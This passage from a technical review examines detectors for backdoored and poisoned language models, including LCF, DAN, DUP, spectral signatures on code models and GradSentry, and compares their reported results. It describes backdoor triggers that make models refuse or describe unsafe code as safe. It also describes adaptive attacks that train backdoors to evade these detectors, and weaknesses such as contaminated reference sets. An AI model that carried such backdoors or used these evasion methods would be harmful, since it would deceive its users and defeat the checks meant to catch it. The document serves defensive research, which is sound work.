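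a² / (a² + 1)

which is always below 1. DUP can detect the text only if the trigger also shifts it in some other direction, and the Calinski-Harabasz score doesn't measure whether a layer reveals such shifts.

A general-purpose chat model may have no suitable classes. A defender could sort clean prompts by topic, but a trigger that makes the model insert vulnerable code has no obvious connection to topics. PKAD also chooses layers by class separation, but this criterion is better justified there because PKAD looks for wrong labels and doesn't need the trigger to show up.

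Class separation can even hinder the filtering of training data. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied poisoned image datasets and found that the layer where poison separated from clean data varied with the attack. Their filter collects unusually large or small values from every hidden layer, then leaves out class-specific features from the last few layers before splitting the dataset into two clusters. With those features included, clean images of different classes would form separate groups, which could hide the split between clean and poisoned images. DUP and FLARE treat class separation in opposite ways, and both choices make sense because DUP measures distance from clean data, while FLARE clusters unlabelled data.

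Researchers could test DUP's assumption by computing the Calinski-Harabasz score and the detection AUROC at every layer for many attacks, then checking whether the two layer rankings agree. The test should include attacks that reuse the model's existing class features, because these are most likely to violate the assumption.

### Why changes between layers can help

Each layer of a decoder such as Llama adds an update to the hidden state it receives, so the state at layer 20 contains variation from all the updates up to that point. Suppose each of 20 updates adds an independent variance of 1 in some direction, and a trigger changes the last one by 4. The state has a variance of 20, so the trigger shifts it by only about 0.9 standard deviations, but it shifts the last update by 4 standard deviations.

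A gradual trigger has the opposite effect. If it adds 0.4 to each of ten updates, each update shifts by only 0.4 standard deviations, but the state after ten layers shifts by 4/√10, or about 1.3 standard deviations. States are therefore better than updates for detecting a slow drift, though updates are better for a sudden jump.

Change scores differ in their baseline for normal change. DUP's score depends only on the text's own changes, without comparing each one to the change that clean texts show at the same layer. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) makes that comparison for a model that processes images and text. It measures the cosine similarity between consecutive states and summarises 36 layer transitions in 108 numbers. It then fits an isolation forest to clean examples, which splits the data at random values and treats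 points as unusual if they take few splits to separate from the rest.

### Reading the whole profile of jumps

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, by Min, Pham and Sun, applies the idea to larger decoders. Their detector, LCF, reads the last prompt token's state at every layer, before the model writes anything. It needs 200 clean prompts and works as follows:

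1. Compute the jump δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ + 1) − h(ℓ) between each pair of consecutive layers.
2. Standardise each entry of the jump using its mean and standard deviation in clean prompts, and take the length of the resulting vector as the layer's score s(ℓ).
3. Standardise s(ℓ) using clean prompts to get z(ℓ). The values for all L layers form a profile z.
4. Compute D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)), where z̄ is the mean clean profile and P is the inverse of its covariance matrix after shrinkage.
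5. Block the prompt if D exceeds a threshold set to flag 10% of clean prompts.

This design needs far fewer estimates than a full Mahalanobis distance at every layer. For a state with 4,096 entries, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values, too many to estimate accurately from 200 prompts. LCF estimates only 4,096 variances per layer, and for a 32-layer model the covariance matrix of the profiles has 528 distinct values.

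LCF can also detect a pattern that isn't visible in any single layer. Suppose the scores of two neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9 in clean prompts. A prompt whose scores are both 2 standard deviations above normal has a D² of about 4. If one score is 2 standard deviations above normal and the other is 2 below, D² is 80, because this combination almost never occurs in clean prompts. DAN's maximum would be 2 in both cases.

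By the same calculation, a signal spread over correlated layers gives a high score only if it breaks their usual correlation, so the paper's claim that such signals score high is too broad. For example, if 32 layers all have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, a prompt 2 standard deviations above normal at every layer has a D² of only about 4.4, while clean prompts average 32.

Min, Pham and Sun tested four models with 14 backdoors each. The backdoors made the models refuse requests or give negative replies. The seven kinds of trigger included words, prefixes, styles and sentence structures. For comparison, the researchers also tested detection using only the jump at the third layer from the end. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that still succeeded, followed by the share of clean prompts that the detector blocked.

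| Model | All layers | One late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% / 12.4% | 9.7% / 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% / 15.2% | 14.2% / 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% / 14.8% | 0.1% / 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% / 15.6% | 8.2% / 10.7% |

Reading all the layers mainly protects against a very bad choice of layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, one refusal backdoor succeeded 70% of the time against the single-layer detector and never against LCF. But on Gemma, the late layer alone was slightly better and blocked fewer clean prompts. The comparison is also uneven because the detectors had different false alarm rates, especially on Qwen2.5-14B, where a looser threshold might have improved the single layer's result too.

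LCF sometimes loses a signal that is strong at one layer. On Llama, a refusal backdoor that combines several triggers succeeded 30% of the time against LCF and 0.5% against the late layer alone. If 32 layers vary independently, D² averages 32 for clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 8. A jump of 3 standard deviations at one layer adds only 9, which is easy to miss in the total.

The paper's headline averages are lower, 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, because they leave out one backdoored model for each. LCF let through about 77% of triggered prompts in both excluded models. Min, Pham and Sun exclude these models because they also misbehaved on clean prompts, so triggered and clean prompts looked alike inside them. Ordinary testing might catch such a model, but a defender who calibrates LCF on it would get little protection.

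False alarms are a more general weakness. The researchers aimed to block 10% of clean prompts, but the rate was above 10% in 53 of the 56 tests, and it was 13–22% in separate tests on models without backdoors. They attribute this to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance should also have produced many rates below 10%. Their calibration may contribute. It leaves out each clean prompt in turn when estimating the covariance of the profiles, but still uses that prompt to set the means and standard deviations for its own jumps, so the prompt looks a little more normal than a new one would. DAN avoids this error by setting aside 20% of its clean texts.

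Combining layers also makes evasion harder. Min, Pham and Sun trained three backdoors in Llama to evade LCF by adding a penalty on its score. At a moderate penalty, the backdoors succeeded against LCF on 15.5%, 2% and 0% of triggered prompts, compared with 97%, 98.5% and 35% against the single late layer. With a stronger penalty, one backdoor succeeded against LCF on 76.5% of triggered prompts, so an attacker who knows the method can sometimes defeat it.

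### Design choices that used known poison

None of these detectors needs poisoned examples to run, but their designers used such examples to develop them. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose the maximum because it gave the best results. Hu, Ding and colleagues tested different numbers of layers and weights on poisoned SST-2, then chose three layers and a weight of 0.9. Min, Pham and Sun compared 16 signals on backdoored Llama models and found that jumps between layers worked best. The detectors may therefore perform somewhat better on these attacks than on new ones.

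A fairer test makes every choice using some attacks and measures the result on others. Min, Pham and Sun did something similar with classifiers trained on labelled LCF profiles from Llama, leaving out one kind of attack at a time and testing the classifier on it. With the best classifier, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.4% for LCF, though they report no false alarm rate for the classifier. A defender could try this without knowing the real trigger by planting practice backdoors in copies of a clean model.

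A detector can also learn from the first attack it catches. *TMT* (2026), which protects models that control robots, trains a predictor on clean runs to estimate how hidden states will change from one layer to the next. When someone confirms that a flagged run was a backdoor attack, the method compares the run's prediction errors at every layer transition with those of clean runs to find which transitions the attack disturbed most. A defender who concentrates on those transitions should also keep an all-layer score, since the next attack may disturb different ones.

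## Do good settings carry over to other models and attacks?

Good settings often fail to carry over. DAN, which scores a text by its most unusual layer, caught every text poisoned with rare words in one paper but missed 41% of them in another paper that used the same model and dataset. Settings for the spectral signature score that worked at one poisoning rate failed at another. A defender who uses published settings should first test them on a copy of the model in which they have planted a backdoor themselves.

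### Three reports on DAN

Chen, Yang and colleagues, who designed DAN, report a FAR of 0.00% for rare-word poisoning of BERT on SST-2. Hu, Ding and colleagues reran DAN as a baseline for DUP and got a FAR of 40.68%, with an AUROC of 90.97%. On Llama 3B, the FAR was 88.82% and the AUROC 62.21%. Chen, Cao and colleagues compared DAN with PKAD, their filter for mislabelled texts, and found that it worked well on inserted words and sentences. The three tests used different settings:

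| | Chen, Yang and colleagues | Hu, Ding and colleagues | Chen, Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | BERT | BERT, BART, Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | Gemma-7b |
| Share of training data poisoned | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Passes through the training data | 3 | 5 | Not stated |
| Clean SST-2 texts | About 1,000, split 80/20 | About 800, split not stated | Full validation set, size not stated |
| Target FRR | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
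| Token read | [CLS] | Not stated | Not stated |

Chen, Cao and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeeded after DAN had screened the inputs. With rare-word triggers, the success rate was 0% on four of their six datasets, 4.6% on MTOP and 5.9% on SST-2. Style triggers were harder to detect. The last column below gives the share of otherwise successful style attacks that DAN missed.

| Dataset | Success without DAN | Success with DAN | Share missed |
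|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AG News | 73.7% | 7.2% | 10% |
| SST-2 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 13% |
| MTOP | 83.9% | 31.0% | 37% |
| BeaverTails | 71.7% | 38.3% | 53% |
| Financial Phrasebank | 88.9% | 66.7% | 75% |

Some of these percentages come from very few texts. The spacing between success rates implies that SST-2, TREC and Financial Phrasebank had about 17, 10 and 9 poisoned test texts, so the 5.9% for rare words on SST-2 is probably a single text.

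### What could explain the gap

The threshold can't explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The higher poisoning rate and longer training are weak explanations. Chen, Yang and colleagues poisoned 50% of the data and trained for five passes when they tested layer-wise poisoning, and DAN still missed none of the poisoned SST-2 texts. But layer-wise poisoning is a different attack, so this result doesn't rule out either explanation.

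The DUP paper itself provides stronger evidence. When Hu, Ding and colleagues averaged DUP's distances over all of BERT's layers, the detector had an AUROC of 99.56% for the rare-word trigger and 99.80% for the fixed-sentence trigger. DAN had 90.97% and 57.96%, apparently on the same backdoored models. The hidden states of those models clearly revealed the triggers, so the rerun of DAN probably did worse because of which vectors it used or how it scored them.

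The covariance estimate is one possible cause. Both papers probably used SST-2's standard validation set of 872 sentences and rounded the number differently. DAN's 80% share is about 700 sentences, fewer than BERT's 768 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the result depends on how the software handles this. The shortage of sentences is much worse for Llama 3B, which has 3,072 dimensions. DUP avoids the problem by using shrinkage. But DAN worked well on Gemma-7b, which also has 3,072 dimensions, perhaps because Chen, Cao and colleagues had more clean texts.

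The choice of token may also explain why the rerun of DAN gave different results, but the DUP paper doesn't give enough detail to check. Llama has no [CLS] token, so the rerun must have used something else for that model. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rerun detected style triggers better than rare-word triggers, the reverse of what Chen, Cao and colleagues found. Averaging over tokens could produce this pattern, because it dilutes a single word more than a style.

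The rerun's thresholds were also poorly calibrated. In 6 of 16 tests on AG News, DAN rejected every clean text, even though the target FRR was 5%. In four of those six tests, its AUROC was about 99.9%, so a different threshold must have given few errors of either kind. These FARs and FRRs therefore reflect the calibration more than the hidden states.

DAN's results also varied between models in Chen, Yang and colleagues' own tests. On SST-2, its FAR for the fixed-sentence attack was 0.27% on BERT, 4.18% on RoBERTa and 44.92% on DeBERTa, another encoder. But it carried over to two attacks in which the attacker plants a backdoor during pretraining without knowing the final task, with FARs of at most 0.45%.

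When attackers trained the model to give poisoned texts hidden states like those of clean texts, DAN missed more poisoned texts but still caught most. Hu, Ding and colleagues ran a similar attack against DUP, but they report only the attack's success rate after DUP had repaired the model. That rate, at most 12.3%, doesn't show how many poisoned texts the detector missed.

### Spectral settings for code models

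*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests settings for filtering training data. The models summarise Python functions, and the attacker wants them to describe triggered code as loading safely from disk. The study varied three settings:

- the number of singular directions, k, from 1 to 50
- the model that supplies the vectors, either CodeBERT or CodeT5, which has both an encoder and a decoder
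- the share of the dataset to remove, 10% or 15%

The study tested the resulting 28 combinations against three triggers at three poisoning rates, retraining the model each time. The fixed and varied triggers are unused code, like those in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's tests, and the adaptive trigger uses Yang, Xu and colleagues' variable renaming. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after filtering, first with the usual setting (k = 10 and removal of 1.5 times the poisoning rate) and then with the best one.

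| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 28.1% | 100% / 42.1% |
| Varied | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.3% | 100% / 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39.0% / 13.7% |

The study concludes that the usual setting is suboptimal in six of the nine cases, where the best setting gives an average gain of 41.67 percentage points. However, the two settings' success rates differ in only five cases, where the average gain is 50 points. These gains are optimistic because each best setting was chosen after the results were known.

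The number of directions, k, mattered most when poison was rare. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor still worked 97.8% of the time on average with k below 10, but only 10.8% with k of 10 or more. Poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along its own direction. Going from 5% to 1% poisoning cuts this variance to about a fifth, so the poison's direction may no longer be among the top few, and a small k would then miss it.

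The study recommends a small k for higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5% poisoning, the average success rate was 75.9% with a small k and 82.2% with a large one. At 10%, the averages were 90.1% and 91.7%. The confidence intervals overlap widely at both rates.

The better source of vectors depended on the trigger. The table gives the average success rate after filtering.

| Trigger | CodeBERT vectors | CodeT5 vectors |
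|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95.6% | 100% |
| Varied | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| Adaptive | 81.8% | 71.1% |

These differences are also uncertain, and the averages can't include all the 1% tests, where most settings with a large k worked. But the filter did make different mistakes with the two models. At 5% poisoning with the adaptive trigger, the poisoned programs it missed with CodeBERT were longer than those it caught (164 tokens against 126). With CodeT5, the missed programs were shorter (44 against 59).

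Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average success rate from 78.4% to 67.3%. The study's text gives a larger gain of 24.45%, which doesn't match its table. Removing more data helps most when poison is common. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the filter removes exactly 10%, every clean example it removes leaves a poisoned one behind.

The best settings at 1% poisoning didn't carry over fully to Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer decoder with 1.5 billion parameters. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the varied trigger, while the fixed trigger still worked every time.

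A defender usually doesn't know the poisoning rate, so advice that depends on it is hard to follow. The study suggests comparing the model's test score with published scores, because a model trained on heavily poisoned data scores unusually high on a test set with the same poison. At 10% poisoning, the summary score rose from 17.7 to about 26. This check requires a poisoned test set, and at 1% poisoning the score barely changed for the varied trigger.

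Counting how much poison a filter removes can also be misleading. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, and a filter catches a share R of the poison while removing a share r of all examples, the clean share of the remaining data is

1 − ε(1 − R)/(1 − r)

If a filter catches 95% of the poison in a set of 100,000 examples, 50 poisoned examples remain at 1% poisoning and 500 at 10%. Across all its tests, the study found that this clean share predicted protection much better than R did, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31. But the two measures must rank filters identically when ε and r are fixed, so it is hard to explain why the study also found a large advantage within the 5% and 10% tests.

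### From screening inputs to filtering training data

DAN's results come from screening new inputs to a finished model, so they don't show what error rates to expect when the same model scores its own training data.

Models usually fit their training examples more closely than new texts. Suppose new clean texts have an average suspicion score of 0 and new poisoned texts an average of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 gives an FRR of 5% and a FAR of 9%. If training lowers the scores of all training examples by 1, the FRR on those examples falls to 0.4% but the FAR rises to 36%. The AUROC doesn't change, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. Setting the threshold on clean training texts would work better, but a defender with a suspect dataset may not know which texts are clean.

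A contaminated reference set causes a different problem. Suppose a share ε of the reference texts carries the trigger, which shifts each of them by the same vector Δ. Let d² be the squared Mahalanobis length of that shift, measured with a clean covariance matrix. The poison moves the reference centre towards itself and adds variance along Δ, so the shift now adds only

(1 − ε)²d² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)d²)

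to a poisoned text's squared distance. However large d² is, this can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε. With d² = 1,000:

| Poisoned share of reference | Added squared distance | Upper limit for any shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1% | 499 | 999 |
| 1% | 90 | 99 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

Squared distances for clean texts in BERT normally vary by about 39, so even an enormous shift would be hard to notice if 5% of the reference texts were poisoned, though it would still stand out at 0.1%. This calculation assumes a single centre and a consistent shift. The three tests of DAN don't show whether the problem occurs in practice, because they all used clean reference texts.

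The spectral score needs no clean reference set. Its results on code are more relevant to filtering than DAN's low FARs, because the study applied the score to training data and then retrained the models.

PKAD avoids the fitting problem because its model hasn't trained on the suspect data, but its results depend on the defender's guess at how much of the data is poisoned. With a guess of 3%, it caught 94.4% of rare-word poison in SST-2 when 2% of the texts were poisoned, but 63.7% when 10% were. The poisoned texts it missed at the 10% rate made up 3.6% of the original dataset, which is more than all the poison at the 2% rate.

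### Varied names as triggers

Most backdoor tests use the same trigger in every poisoned text. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested a more varied trigger. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained one of a set of "Alice-like" names, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. It trained the detector only on Alice-like prompts, as examples of normal text.

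An earlier version used only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed just by responding to "Bob". The new reference prompts used four Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve new names of each kind. The test questions were also harder than the reference questions, so a detector could flag a prompt as triggered just because its question was harder.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 87.1% over ten question sets, after EleutherAI left out two on which the model didn't properly learn the behaviour. AUROC varied widely between question sets. The table compares the average over single layers with the result of combining layers.

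| Question set | Average single layer | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 63.5% | 100% |
| Hemisphere | 82.1% | 98.8% |
| Multiplication | 86.9% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 88.5% | 100% |
| Addition | 90.0% | 100% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 54.6% | 56.8% |

Combining layers gave almost perfect detection on five of these sets but did little better than guessing on NLI. EleutherAI also had trouble with a sentiment set and a science set. Given the poor results on NLI and sentiment, a detector that works on arithmetic may not work on language tasks.

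The distance had about the same average AUROC on questions where the accurate and unreliable rules agree (86.6%) as on those where they disagree (85.6%), so it was not simply detecting wrong answers. The model's states often differed between the two kinds of prompt even when both called for the same answer.

On NLI, measuring effects on the output worked better than reading hidden states directly, raising the AUROC from 56.8% to 90.8%. EleutherAI estimated how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average, then computed the Mahalanobis distance between these estimated effects. Averaged over all ten sets, however, this method did worse than hidden states, with an AUROC of 80.5%.

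Access to all the test prompts at once helped more consistently. EleutherAI used a score that combines the Mahalanobis distance with the direction in which the test data varies most, after adjusting for normal variation. Its average AUROC was 93.6%. Someone filtering a training set also has all the examples, but would need trusted reference texts to use this score. Rare poison would also add much less variance to the training set than many Bob-like prompts add to a test set.

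### Scoring gradients instead of hidden states

GradSentry, the 2026 filter by Zhao and colleagues, avoids having to choose a token. Like GraCeFul, it uses the gradient for the model's output layer, which already pools the hidden states. It scores each example separately:

1. Compute the gradient matrix G for the example, and keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values s₁, …, s₁₆, which measure the strength of G in its main directions.
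3. Divide each by their sum to get shares pⱼ.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
5. Flag the example if H exceeds a threshold.

H is 0 if G has only one direction and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four equally strong directions and no others, it is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model learns both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from them, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

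Answer length could produce the same pattern. If the loss covers only the answer, each answer token contributes one direction, so an answer of L tokens can't score above log L / log 16 when L is below 16. The maximum is 0.58 for a five-token answer and 0.75 for an eight-token answer. The best threshold was about 0.75 on three of the four datasets. In the question-answering data, the attacker's addition is longer than a typical correct answer. Testing an attack that replaces an answer with a wrong one of the same length would show how much of GradSentry's success depends on length.

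CUBE is the only hidden-state filter for which a matched comparison with GradSentry is available. Zhao and colleagues ran both filters on Llama-2-7B, using the same four datasets, four triggers and 10% poisoning rate. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and CUBE caught at least 98.2% in each. The filters differed mainly in false alarms. GradSentry's F1 scores were 97.4–99.9% on three datasets and 69.7–73.4% on WebQA, while CUBE's ranged from 31.3% to 71.0%. GradSentry's WebQA scores imply that it flagged 8–10% of the clean examples there.

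GradSentry also did better on data with no poison, keeping an average of 97.2% of examples, compared with 73.4% for CUBE. It caught all the poison at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. CUBE keeps the largest cluster, so it can't work when most of the data is poisoned and the poison forms one cluster. The comparison doesn't show that gradients are better than hidden states, because CUBE also differs from GradSentry in using clustering. There is also no matched test of GradSentry against DAN or DUP, which screen inputs to classifiers.

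Zhao and colleagues tried to evade GradSentry by adding relevant text to poisoned prompts and blending the malicious answers with normal ones. GradSentry still caught all the poisoned text in eight tests. These attacks targeted the gradient score, so they can't be compared with the attacks that disguised hidden states to evade DAN.

GradSentry still requires choosing a weight matrix, and therefore a layer. In one test, the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8%, and some matrices in the last transformer layer did almost as well. The best matrix from a middle layer had an F1 of 95.4% with an ideal threshold but only 18.2% with the automatic one.

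GradSentry sets its threshold at the dip between two peaks in the scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip. The best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, and it also differed between datasets. Besides the threshold, the defender must choose how many singular values to use and how much of the gradient matrix to keep. Because GradSentry needs an answer to compute a loss, it can filter training examples but can't screen a prompt before the model responds.
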